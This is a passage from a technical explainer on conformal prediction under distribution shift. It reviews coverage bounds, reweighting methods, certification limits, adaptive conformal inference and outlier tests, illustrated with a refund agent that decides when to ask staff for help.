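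Based on single-order refunds, the rejector might estimate that the agent is 96% likely to be right about the reseller's message and staff 98%. By those estimates, acting costs $4 and asking costs $7, so the agent pays. But if the agent is in fact always wrong on such requests and staff are right half the time, then at $2,000 a mistake, acting costs $2,000 and asking costs $1,005.

Estimates can also fail under much more ordinary changes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service. The system detected more cancers than the first human reader. When the researchers then ran it alongside live screening at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough that they had to recalibrate the system's thresholds.

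Of the four methods, the one from Duy and colleagues makes the weakest assumptions about new inputs, which may arrive in any order, even an adversarial one. It limits regret, the extra loss compared with the best single rule from a fixed class, chosen in hindsight. Under further technical assumptions, expected regret over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average extra loss per case shrinks towards zero. For 10,000 requests, T^(2/3) is about 464 before multiplying by the constants in the bound, so the agent could get all ten novel requests wrong and still stay within it. The best fixed rule might get them wrong too. Another drawback is that, on the schedule used in the proof, the agent would choose at random among paying, refusing and asking in about 700 of its first 10,000 decisions.

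If the company could recognise a novel request, the $5 price of asking staff would hardly matter. It is 0.25% of $2,000, so asking is worthwhile once staff are a quarter of a percentage point more likely to be right than the agent. The company needs a reason from outside the data to believe that they are, and theorems about asking a mentor assume it. Staff could do better because they can phone the reseller, consult a manager or take an action that isn't on the agent's list. But if they work through the same checklist as the agent, they will pay too.

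## How the guarantees fail when conditions change

The proof of conformal coverage uses exchangeability in one step, to show that the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. If conditions change after calibration, that step fails. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an inequality that holds for any data and bounds how much coverage a change can remove.

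### The bound on lost coverage

With a 90% target, call a score strange if it is among the highest 10% of all n + 1 scores, including the new one. The prediction set misses the right answer exactly when the new case's score is strange. Without exchangeability, the new case, which comes last in the list, may have a strange score more often than the others. To measure the difference, Barber and colleagues compare the real list of scores with one in which the new case and calibration case i have swapped places. The new case's score is just as likely to be strange after the swap, because swapping two scores doesn't change which ones are highest, but it now stands in position i. Its chance of being strange can therefore exceed the chance for position i in the real list by at most the total variation distance between the two lists. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities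 that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. At most 10% of the scores can be strange at once, so averaging over all positions gives

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1),

where dᵢ is the distance for the swap with case i. In the general version, engineers give each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and the lost coverage is at most Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ). Lower weights on the cases that least resemble the new one tighten the bound, at the price of relying on fewer cases.

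The distances are between scores, not whole requests. If more customers start writing from their phones and the agent ignores that detail, the requests change but their scores don't, and no coverage is lost. A change can also raise coverage, and a matching upper bound limits the increase. Without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will rise or fall.

### A new class that no set can contain

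Suppose 1 request in 1,000 now comes from a thief who controls a customer's account. The right answer, "lock the account", is not among the agent's options, so no prediction set can contain it. If the prediction sets still contain the right answer for 90% of the other requests, overall coverage is 0.999 × 90%, or 89.91%.

For independent cases, each dᵢ in the bound is at most 2d − d², where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of a calibration case and the new case. Here d is 0.001, so the bound limits the loss to about 0.2 percentage points. The actual loss is 0.09 percentage points.

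The sets now miss the right answer on an average of 1,009 of the 10,000 weekly requests, up from 1,000. Chance alone moves that number by about 30 from week to week, so the company would not notice the extra nine, even though coverage on the hijacked accounts is zero. The table shows what happens as the new class grows, assuming a large calibration set.

| Share of requests in the new class | Coverage of all requests | Lowest coverage the bound allows | Coverage of the new class |
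|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 0% |
| 1% | 89.1% | 88.0% | 0% |
| 10% | 81% | 71% | 0% |
| 30% | 63% | 39% | 0% |

In each row, the loss equals the share of requests affected multiplied by the fall in coverage among them. The same loss matters more when the target is stricter. If the company had calibrated for 99.9% coverage, ten hijacked accounts a week would raise the number of misses from 10 to 20.

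The company can't calculate the bound from its calibration data, because d depends on requests it has not yet received. Barber and colleagues suggest relying on general knowledge of how conditions are likely to change. They add that if a new case comes from a distribution that doesn't resemble the old data at all, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

Two experiments measured the loss of coverage on real data, with a target of 90%. In the first, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the true values for electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. Shuffling the same records into random order, which makes them exchangeable, raised coverage to 89.9%. The second experiment used American counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote changed between 2016 and 2020 in the rest of the country, and coverage was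 74.3%.

### Eight tasks under the same shift

The bound limits how far coverage can fall under a given shift, but the actual drop also depends on the model. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, compared eight tasks from one set of supply-chain records. Each task is to predict one field of a sales order or of an item on an order, such as the payment terms. For each task, Lee trained 50 gradient-boosted tree models on records from before February 2020, changing only the random seed. Such a model adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Lee then calibrated 90% prediction sets on the first half of the records from February to July 2020. Coverage was measured on the second half and on records from after July, when the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted trade.

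| Field to predict | Options | Coverage up to July 2020 | Coverage after July | Loss in points | Importance of the top input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54.2% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47.3% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 48.8% |
| Delivery terms (item) | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 28.9% |
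| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 23.9% |
| Delivery terms (order) | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 23.7% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 42.6% |

The losses ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 points across tasks, although the period was the same for all of them. As a control, Lee trained models on records from 2018, calibrated them on the first half of 2019 and tested them on the second half. No task lost more than 2 points, so the method worked in ordinary times.

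An average can hide large differences between models. For the shipping point, mean coverage after July was 72.7% but the median was 89.9%, because coverage held up in most of the 50 models and fell sharply in a few. All 50 had the same training data and faced the same shift. In all eight tasks, models with above-average coverage before July tended to have below-average coverage afterwards.

On the three worst tasks, the models also became more confident, with entropy falling by 0.7 to 2.0. Entropy rose on the four other tasks for which Lee reports it. A company that watched for falling confidence would have noticed the milder failures but been reassured about the most severe ones.

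Lee attributes the collapse to confident misclassification, but accuracy rose slightly on two of the three worst tasks and by 11.9 points on shipping conditions. Some of the lost coverage may instead come from empty sets, which would lead an agent to ask a question rather than make a mistake. An option's score was its own probability plus that of every likelier option, and the set included only options scoring at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.95 and a model gives its first choice a probability of 0.98, the set is empty even when that choice is right.

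Standard tests for distribution shift didn't separate severe losses of coverage from mild ones. Lee ran three tests, and all of them detected a shift on every task. One was a classifier trained to tell old records from new ones, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Another was an index from credit scoring, for which Lee counted any value above 0.002 as a shift, although the usual cutoff is 0.1. None of the three had a rank correlation above 0.19 with the loss of coverage.

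### Dependence on one input as a warning sign

Lee proposes a check that engineers can run before deployment. It uses SHAP, a method that divides each of the model's predictions among its inputs, and treats a high share of total importance for the top input as a warning sign. Across the eight tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss. A cutoff of 40% flags all four tasks that lost more than 15 points, but also the sales office task, which lost almost nothing.

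Unfamiliar input values are a plausible cause. The models for shipping conditions and the sales group used the document number as their main input, and only 2% of its values occurred both in the training records and after July. They therefore had to predict nearly every new case from a value absent from the training records. The sales office model relied on the sales organisation, where the overlap was 61%.

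The evidence for a fixed cutoff is weaker. Lee chose 40% by looking at these same eight tasks, and the number of options predicted the loss almost as well on them, with a correlation of 0.74. Adding eight more datasets raised the overall correlation to 0.85, or 0.77 after controlling for the number of options. But four of the added datasets had no real shift, so they could show only that no problem appeared without one. Among the other four, the check correctly flagged a forest-cover dataset that lost 81.8 points but missed a network-intrusion dataset that lost 15.9 points on average.

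How reliable this sign is also depends on the type of model. In a neural network trained on the sales group task, the top input had only 27.5% of the importance, yet the model still lost 78.4 points. In CatBoost, another program for gradient-boosted trees, one input had 53.7% of the importance on the shipping conditions task, but the model lost only 1.1 points, compared with 71.6 for Lee's main models. On the shipping point task, CatBoost lost 61.8 points, compared with 18.5 for the main models. Heavy dependence on an input whose values keep changing is a good reason to distrust a model, but a low share is not evidence that a model is safe, especially if it is a neural network.

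### Whole classes hidden by the average

Average coverage can look acceptable while some classes have no coverage at all. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested three families of zero-shot image models, which match a picture to written class names without training on labelled examples for the task. They calibrated 90% prediction sets on ordinary photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, then showed the models sketches of the same objects.

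Average coverage fell only to about 86%, but the worst class had zero coverage. In each family, 10–12% of the classes had coverage below 70%. With 50 sketches per class, sampling noise would almost never push a class that low if its true coverage were 90%. The average stayed high because the sets contained the right class 97–99% of the time when the model's first choice was correct. The rate was 65–75% when the first choice was wrong, as it mostly was in the failing classes.

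Results on photographs gave almost no indication of which classes would fail on sketches. For OpenAI's CLIP, a class's coverage on sketches had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the model's accuracy on sketches of that class, but only 0.14 with its accuracy on photographs of that class. Sharma and Dutta also tested coverage and confidence on photographs as predictors, and found no correlation above 0.19. They note that a more complex predictor built from the same data might do better.

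Accuracy on sketches rose from 48% with the smallest CLIP model to 61% with the largest, but the share of classes with coverage below 70% stayed at 11–12%. Raising the coverage target to 99.9% didn't help much either. Coverage for the worst class reached 31%, and the average prediction set contained 453 of the 1,000 classes.

Coverage can be low for some classes even without a shift, because classes differ in difficulty. On a dataset of 196 car models, with calibration and test pictures from the same source, CLIP had 90% coverage on average but 18% on its worst class. A shift can also make easy classes hard.

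Unequal coverage between classes also means that average coverage can fall when the mix of requests changes. Suppose the refund agent's sets cover 95% of requests that deserve payment and 45% of those that deserve refusal. If 10% of requests deserve refusal, average coverage is 90%. If a wave of fraud raises that share to 30%, average coverage falls to 80%, even though coverage within each class is unchanged.

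*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* demonstrates this on images of lymph-node tissue. When the researchers resampled the test images to change the proportion with tumours, coverage no longer met the target. Coverage also missed the target on images from two clinics not used in training, but recalibrating with 1,000 images from those clinics restored it. On a separate dataset of skin lesions, with no shift, average coverage was on target, but the prediction sets included the correct diagnosis more often than promised for harmless moles and less often for melanoma. A clinic with a higher proportion of melanoma than the calibration data would therefore get lower coverage overall.

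### When the loss is small and when it is ruinous

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods that predict a number with an interval around it. The tests used seven engineering datasets, a coverage target of 95% and increasing levels of shift. The first level was a random split of the data. At the second, the new cases were concentrated at one end of a variable such as temperature but still overlapped the training cases. At the third, the new cases lay in a range or regime with little or no training data.

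Three conformal methods that always return an interval averaged 96% coverage at the first level, 89–94% at the second and 48–75% at the third. Across all 11 methods that always return an interval (a twelfth could abstain), average coverage at the third level ranged from 40% to 75%, with no reliable difference in interval quality. The average loss of coverage at the second level was modest, but most methods covered their worst subgroup 5 to 10 percentage points less often than the average.

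The kind of shift mattered more than the method. On five datasets, the third level required extrapolation, such as predicting a power plant's output on days hotter than any in the training data, and average coverage was 46%. On the other two, the inputs stayed mostly within the familiar range but their relation to the answer changed, as when an engine developed a new type of fault or an air-quality sensor calibrated before December kept running through the winter. Average coverage on these two was 81%. This loss is smaller but harder to notice, because the inputs show little sign of it.

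Coverage tended to fall more where prediction error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across methods and datasets. Intervals have to widen to cover larger errors, and some models can't widen theirs. A decision tree's prediction stays the same beyond the edge of its training range. One tree-based method, trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing, predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre at 40% glazing, the same as at 25%. The true average was 25.4, and the tree-based methods' intervals covered only 2–4% of these buildings. Conformal calibration didn't help, because the amount of widening was based on data from the range where the predictions were good.

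Gaussian processes, which become less certain with distance from the training data, had the highest coverage at the third level. On a dataset of ship engines, one version covered every new case, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of observed values. Intervals that wide are useless as predictions, but they are a clear signal to ask for help. Choosing a different version based on its results on the old data reduced coverage to 80% on the ship engines, while the same procedure raised coverage from 8% to 48% on the buildings. At the third level, models tuned on old data beat the default settings in only 49% of comparisons.

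Coverage can also fail when conditions haven't changed, if engineers split the data badly. One dataset held many readings from each engine. When Lawal and colleagues put readings from the same engine in both the training and calibration data, coverage on new engines fell by up to 6 points, because the model was calibrated on its errors for engines it had already seen, which were too small. The refund company would make the same mistake if it trained and calibrated its agent on requests from the same customers and then used it for new customers.

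When an agent asks for help if its set holds several options, whether the sets grow or shrink can matter as much as their coverage. On the sketches, CLIP's average set grew from 11.5 classes to 26.7, and its single-option sets still contained the right class 89% of the time. An agent that acted only on those sets would have asked far more often without making many more mistakes. If a model becomes more confident instead, its sets can shrink to one wrong option, and the agent will act on it without asking.

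How much a change would cost the refund company depends on these differences. Suppose a shoe sale raises wrong-size requests from 10% to 30% of all requests, and the agent's sets cover 85% of them. Overall coverage falls only from 90% to about 89%, because the agent has handled this kind of request before and the right answers haven't changed. Now suppose the company cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, and 20% of requests arrive between day 31 and day 60. The agent's set for each of these requests contains only "pay", which used to be right 90% of the time and is now always wrong. Overall coverage falls by 18 points, and the agent makes 2,000 wrong payments a week, at a cost of $200,000.

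## Correcting for changes that can be described or measured

After a shoe sale, old requests still have the right answers, but their proportions no longer match those of new requests. Engineers can correct for this mismatch only if they know something about the change, such as how the mix of requests has shifted, how far it could have shifted, or which recent predictions were wrong.

### Reweighting the old cases

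Suppose a sale raises wrong-size requests from 20% of all requests to 60%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects for such a change by weighting each calibration case by its likelihood ratio, which is how common such an input is among new cases divided by how common it was among old ones. Wrong-size requests get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and all other requests get 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

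Shuffling the new request into a pile with 100 calibration requests shows why this works. Without a shift, each of the 101 requests is equally likely to be the new one. After the sale, a wrong-size request is six times as likely to be the new one as a request of any other kind, because their weights are 3 and 0.5. In general, the probability that a given request is the new one is its weight divided by the total weight of the pile. For 90% coverage, the threshold must therefore leave at most 10% of the total weight above it. The new request's score is unknown, so the method counts it as infinitely high.

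With 20 wrong-size requests and 80 others, the calibration weights add up to 100. Ordinary conformal prediction would leave nine scores above the threshold. If six of those nine belong to wrong-size requests, the sets miss the right answer on 30% of wrong-size requests and about 4% of the others. Once the sale starts, they miss it on about 20% of all requests. For a new wrong-size request, the total weight is 103, and at most 10% of that, or 10.3, may lie above the threshold. The new request counts for 3, which leaves 7.3, enough for, say, two wrong-size scores and two others. The threshold therefore rises, and the sets grow.

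The correction effectively shrinks the calibration set, because 20 of the requests now carry 60% of the weight. A common way to estimate the equivalent number of equally weighted requests is to divide the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here that gives 100²/200 = 50, half the actual number. Coverage then varies between calibration sets by about 4 percentage points instead of 3.

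The set contains every option whenever the new request's weight exceeds 10% of the total, which in this example means a weight above about 11. A kind of request that could never have appeared in the old data has an infinite likelihood ratio, so all the weight falls on the new case and the agent always asks. The theorem excludes such requests, however, because it requires every new kind of input to have been possible before. The weighting helps only if the weights depend on whatever makes the request new. If they depend only on whether a request is about sizes, the reseller's message about forty orders gets a weight of 0.5, like any other request.

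Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. They created a shift by resampling the test cases with known weights. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal prediction covered an average of 82.2% of the shifted cases, and the weighted version covered 90.8%.

In practice, engineers have to estimate the weights. They can train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from unlabelled new ones and use the odds p/(1 − p) as the weight, where p is the classifier's probability that an input is new. In the wing experiment, weights from two kinds of classifier both gave 91.0% coverage. The test was favourable because there were only five input variables and the shift had exactly the form that one of the classifiers assumes. The other classifier was sometimes certain that a case was new, which makes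 the weight infinite, so the researchers capped its probabilities at 0.99. Such a cap also limits how strongly an unfamiliar case can push the system towards asking.

Estimated weights are least useful when the change is drastic. In Lee's supply-chain records, a classifier could tell old records from new ones more than 99.9% of the time. Weights from such a classifier would be close to zero for nearly every calibration case and enormous for nearly every new one, so the sets would contain every option. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite several results that guarantee approximate coverage when the weights are approximately right. Weighting doesn't help with the shorter return period, where every weight is 1 and the agent keeps paying.

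### Reweighting by the right answer

Under label shift, the weights depend on the right answer instead of the input. In the fraud wave, past requests that deserved refusal get a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and those that deserved payment get 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) adapts conformal prediction to such weights. The agent doesn't know the right answer to the new request, so it gives the request a weight of 3 when testing whether "refuse" belongs in the set and 0.78 when testing "pay".

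The company can estimate the new shares without new labels. Suppose the agent used to choose "refuse" on 80% of requests that deserved refusal and on 5% of the others. Under label shift, those two rates stay the same. If the agent now chooses "refuse" on 27.5% of requests, the share r that deserves refusal satisfies 0.8r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.275, so r is 30%. With only 400 new requests, chance moves this estimate by about 3 percentage points, and the estimated weight for refusals could easily be 2.7 or 3.3. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) therefore computes confidence intervals for the weights and accounts for that uncertainty when building the sets.

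Calibrating separately for each correct answer needs no weights. It gives 90% coverage for both payments and refusals, and therefore for any mix of the two, though the prediction sets are often larger.

### Unlabelled new cases and similarity

Several recent methods relax the requirement to know the weights. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) assumes that new cases come from the same groups as old ones, mixed in unknown proportions. A second model estimates the probability that a new case belongs to each group. For example, it might give a request a 70% chance of being about clothing and a 30% chance of being about electronics. The method then uses the lowest threshold at which 0.7 times the coverage on past clothing requests plus 0.3 times the coverage on past electronics requests reaches 90%, with a small correction for sample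 size. The coverage guarantee requires the second model's probabilities to be accurate, at least on average within every possible mixture of the groups.

When nobody has recorded the groups, Wang and colleagues weight calibration cases by their similarity to the new case in the model's internal representation, and drop the least similar. They tested this version only in experiments. Some calibration cases will always rank as the most similar, even when none closely resembles the new case.

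*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) uses the scores that a classifier can compute for every option in an unlabelled case. The right answer's score must lie between the lowest and highest of these. Across many new cases, the lowest and highest scores form two distributions that bracket the unknown distribution of the right answers' scores, and the method chooses calibration weights that minimise a bound on the lost coverage. The bound may be loose, and it limits the average loss over all coverage targets, not the loss at the company's own target. It also fails if the right answer is missing from the list, as with the hijacked account, because that answer's score may then fall outside the two extremes.

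The model can also label the new cases itself. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) show that trusting all of those labels makes the threshold too strict. With the score they use, the right answer never scores lower than the model's first choice, and the sets almost never hold more than one option. Their method keeps the model's label where the model is confident and substitutes a random one where it is uncertain, which raises the threshold. They tested it on images altered with noise and changes in appearance, with a coverage target of 80%.

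| Images | Coverage, old labels | Coverage, their method | Average set size, their method | Average set size, true new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, strong shift | 24% | 53% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10, moderate shift | 52% | 91% | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), moderate shift | 67% | 92% | 22.1 | 10.3 |

The last column shows the set size after calibration on correctly labelled new images. That calibration gave coverage close to 80% in every row. The method did better than the old labels each time, but it overshot the target on two datasets and fell far short on the third. A company without new labels couldn't tell whether the method had overshot or fallen short.

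### Certifying a minimum answer rate under shift

Yu and Liu's certificate, which limits the selective risk and guarantees a minimum answer rate, assumes that conditions don't change. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies the same two limits under covariate shift. Its procedure uses labelled old cases to certify the selective risk and unlabelled new cases to certify the answer rate. It returns a threshold only if it can certify both limits for the new cases. The procedure needs more data as the required answer rate approaches the highest achievable rate, and halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of labelled cases needed.

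If the weights are unknown and the change can take any form, no procedure can do this reliably, even when no weight exceeds 2. The proof describes two worlds that look the same in the data. In both, most of the requests that matter come in pairs of similar wordings. The agent is wrong 25% of the time on one wording in each pair and 75% on the other, and the two were equally common in the old data. In the first world, the safer wording of every pair becomes three times as common as the riskier one, so the error rate on these requests falls from 50% to 37.5%. In the second, the reverse happens, and the error rate rises to 62.5%.

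Suppose the company wants the agent to answer at least half of all requests and get at most half of its answers wrong. In the first world the agent could answer 75% of requests within that error limit, but in the second it could answer less than 44%. To tell the worlds apart, the company needs a labelled old request, as evidence about which wording is riskier, and an unlabelled new request from the same pair, as evidence about which wording has become more common. However much data the company collects, there could be so many pairs that almost none has both. A procedure that rarely issues false certificates must nearly always refuse to certify in the second world, and because it can't reliably tell the worlds apart, it must also refuse at least half the time in the first.

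Liu and colleagues therefore divide inputs into a few groups in advance and assume that the groups' proportions can change but the mix within each group stays the same, so they have to estimate only one weight per group. In a test on 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure issued certificates in 583 when given the weights and in 8 when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates was wrong. A version of weighted conformal prediction, which doesn't guarantee both limits, certified thresholds in 40 settings and significantly exceeded the permitted failure rate in all 40.

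In one setting, the procedure needed 16,384 cases to certify every time with known weights and 1,048,576 with estimated weights, though part of that difference comes from other details of the two versions. Using more groups makes the assumption more likely to hold but requires more data. With about a million cases, the procedure certified every time with four groups, 72% of the time with eight and never with sixteen.

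The researchers also tried real question-answering data. They calibrated on SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested on NewsQA, which has questions about news articles. The system had to answer at least 60% of questions with at most 10% of its answers wrong. For both language models tested, the procedure approved no threshold in any of the 1,000 runs. This appears to have been right, since a later check against the correct answers showed that, at a 10% error rate, Llama-3-8B could have answered only about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 21%. A simpler method that used the estimated weights without a safety margin approved a threshold for Llama in 99.9% of runs, and 27.8% of the resulting answers were wrong.

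A certificate can still be false if the mix changes within a group, and the procedure's output would not reveal this. Liu and colleagues simulated such changes and found that the certified thresholds broke the limits.

### Allowing for any shift up to a stated size

The company can also assume a limit on the size of a change instead of measuring it. If the calibration cases are independent and the new case comes from a distribution at total variation distance d from theirs, coverage falls by at most d, about half the loss that the general bound in the previous section allows. To keep 90% coverage under any shift up to d = 0.05, the company can calibrate for 95%. For shifts up to d = 0.1, it would have to calibrate for 100%, so every set would contain every option.

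Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe a more general version by Cauchois and colleagues that covers other measures of distance. They point out that this version has no data for estimating the size of the shift, so the engineers must choose it themselves. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) connects this approach to sensitivity analysis in causal inference, where researchers ask how far an unmeasured factor could change their conclusions.

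Worst-case sets give little protection against rare novel cases. If these make up 0.1% of requests, calibrating for 90.1% coverage is enough to keep average coverage at 90%, even if the sets miss the right answer to every novel case.

### Estimating the chance of a new class

Suppose staff record how they resolved 1,000 past requests. Most ended in payment or refusal, but five each needed a resolution that staff used only once, such as locking an account. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next request will need a new resolution is the number of resolutions used only once divided by the number of requests, which is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. This again relies on exchangeability. Each request was equally likely to have come last, and the last request would have needed a new resolution only if no other request shared its resolution, which is true of five of the 1,000.

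*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds prediction sets on this idea. Ordinary sets can't contain an unseen type, so if the next type is new with probability P, their coverage is at most 1 − P and may be as low as 1 − α − P. The paper adds a "joker" that stands for every type not yet seen. If the joker is in the set, the agent knows that the right answer may not be on its list.

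The method divides the permitted error between two mistakes: leaving out the joker when the type is new, and leaving out the right answer when the type is known. To decide on the joker, it computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the new case has an unseen type. A simple p-value is the Good–Turing estimate with the new case counted as one more one-off type, here (5 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or 0.6%. If the company allows 1 percentage point of error for unseen types, 0.6% is below the limit, so the method leaves the joker out of every set. If it allows only 0.5 points, the joker goes into every set and the agent always asks. Adding the joker only for suspicious requests requires a p-value that also uses their content, and that p-value depends on how strange the new types look.

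Sets with the joker have their intended coverage only if old and new cases are exchangeable. Xie and colleagues assume that the same process could always have produced an unseen type. Five resolutions that each appeared only once in last year's requests help estimate how often such rare resolutions occur, but they can't help predict the effects of a battery recall that begins next week.

### Adjusting after each mistake

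Without exchangeability, no useful method can guarantee coverage for the next case. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains that researchers therefore aim for coverage on average over time. Gibbs and Candès do this with adaptive conformal inference, which changes the error level after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target, αₜ is the level used to build the set for case t, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if that set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, each hit raises the level by 0.5 percentage points and each miss lowers it by 4.5, which makes later sets larger. Nine hits offset one miss. Starting from 10%, three misses in a row take the level to −3.5%. While the level is below zero, every set contains every option and so counts as a hit. The agent therefore asks about the next seven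 requests, after which the level is back at zero.

This mechanism also proves the guarantee. A level below zero can't fall further, because a set with every option never misses. A level above 1 can't rise further, because the set is then empty and always misses. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(αT − number of misses), with t = T,

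and since the left side is bounded, the average error can't stay far from the target. If the level starts at 10%, the difference is at most (0.9 + 0.05)/(0.05T), or 19/T. After 1,900 cases, the average is within one percentage point of the target. This holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chooses.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, using a step of 0.005 and a coverage target of 90%. On the four stocks where a fixed level failed most clearly, the adaptive level kept coverage, averaged over two-year windows, within the range expected from chance. The fixed level failed badly on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. A smaller step makes the level steadier but slower to react. A step of 0.005 also loosens the bound from 19/T to 181/T.

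Long-run average coverage is a weak guarantee, because useless sets can satisfy it. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a baseline that ignores the data and outputs only full and empty sets. For a 90% target, nine in ten sets contain every option and one contains none, which gives exactly 90% coverage. A refund agent using these sets would ask about every request. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) shows that the proof for adaptive conformal inference still holds if the sets are completely random whenever the level is between 0 and 1. The guarantee comes from the feedback alone, regardless of how good the predictions are.

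Researchers have looked for stricter measures, such as regret relative to the best fixed threshold. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives an example of an algorithm that meets the coverage target by outputting only the widest and narrowest sets, but whose regret grows in proportion to the number of cases. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) argues that low regret often doesn't correspond to good coverage, and that correct long-run average coverage doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any one time.

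Other successors change the update itself. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) describes versions that adjust the threshold directly, in steps that shrink over time so that the threshold settles at the right value if conditions are stable. Another version, Bellman conformal inference, chooses its intervals using forecasts several steps ahead.

All of these methods require the true outcomes. A stock's volatility is known the next day, but the refund company may never find out that it paid a claim it should have refused. Having staff check every decision would cost as much as running without the agent. The company could instead check a random 500 requests a week for $2,500 and update the level only on those. The bound would then depend on the number of checked requests, so after a week the average error among them could still be 3.8 percentage points (19/500) from the target.

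The correction also comes too late for the first novel case. The agent pays the reseller and the company loses $2,000. If staff discover the mistake, the level drops by 4.5 points, but nine hits on ordinary requests restore it. The next novel request comes about 1,000 requests later on average, and by then the miss has almost no effect on the level.

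## Detecting that conditions have changed

The corrections in the previous section help only if someone notices they are needed. Engineers can test whether a single request is unlike past ones, or whether the stream of requests has changed. The two tests can give different results. An executor's claim for a dead customer may be the only odd request in an ordinary week. When the company shortens its return period, the correct answers to many requests change, but no single request looks unusual.

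### Testing one case against the past

In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) test a single case with the kind of p-value used earlier to build prediction sets for groups, but with any measure of strangeness. The p-value is the new case's rank, counting from the strangest, divided by one more than the number of calibration cases. If ordinary requests are exchangeable with the calibration cases, an agent that refers every request with a p-value of 1% or less will refer at most 1% of ordinary requests on average, whichever measure it uses.

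The number of calibration cases limits how small the p-value can be. With 99 cases, the smallest possible value is 1/100, even for a request unlike anything the company has ever received. To refer only 1 ordinary request in 1,000, the company needs at least 999 calibration cases. The agent then refers a request only if it is stranger than all 999. It refers about 10 ordinary requests a week, which cost $50 to review. If the 10 novel requests also rank above all 999, this saves nearly $20,000. But the guarantee limits only how many ordinary requests the agent refers. How many novel ones it catches depends on how well the measure of strangeness separates them from ordinary requests, and converting that measure to a p-value doesn't improve the separation.

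The limit on ordinary referrals is also an average over calibration sets. With 999 cases, about one set in ten will by chance contain no very strange requests, and the agent then refers more than 0.23% of ordinary requests, or 23 a week. Bates and colleagues also give a more conservative p-value that is valid, with a chosen confidence, for the company's own calibration set, but the agent catches fewer outliers when it uses this p-value.

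A company might prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the share of referred requests that turn out to be ordinary. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, works with conformal p-values but needs far more calibration data when novel cases are rare, as *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) also points out. To flag k of the week's 10,000 requests with the false discovery rate limited to 10%, the procedure requires k p-values of at most k × 0.1/10,000. For ten requests, that threshold is 1 in 10,000, which requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. With only 999 cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 1,000, so the procedure flags either no requests or at least 100.

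### Empty sets as a signal

A classifier can run a similar test for each possible answer. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (2019) describes prediction sets that include an answer only if the input is typical of past cases with that answer. If the input isn't typical of the past cases for any answer, the set is empty and the classifier abstains.

In earlier sections, a set was empty because no option had a suitable probability. Here a set can be empty even if the model gives "pay" a probability of 99%, because the message may be untypical of every answer.

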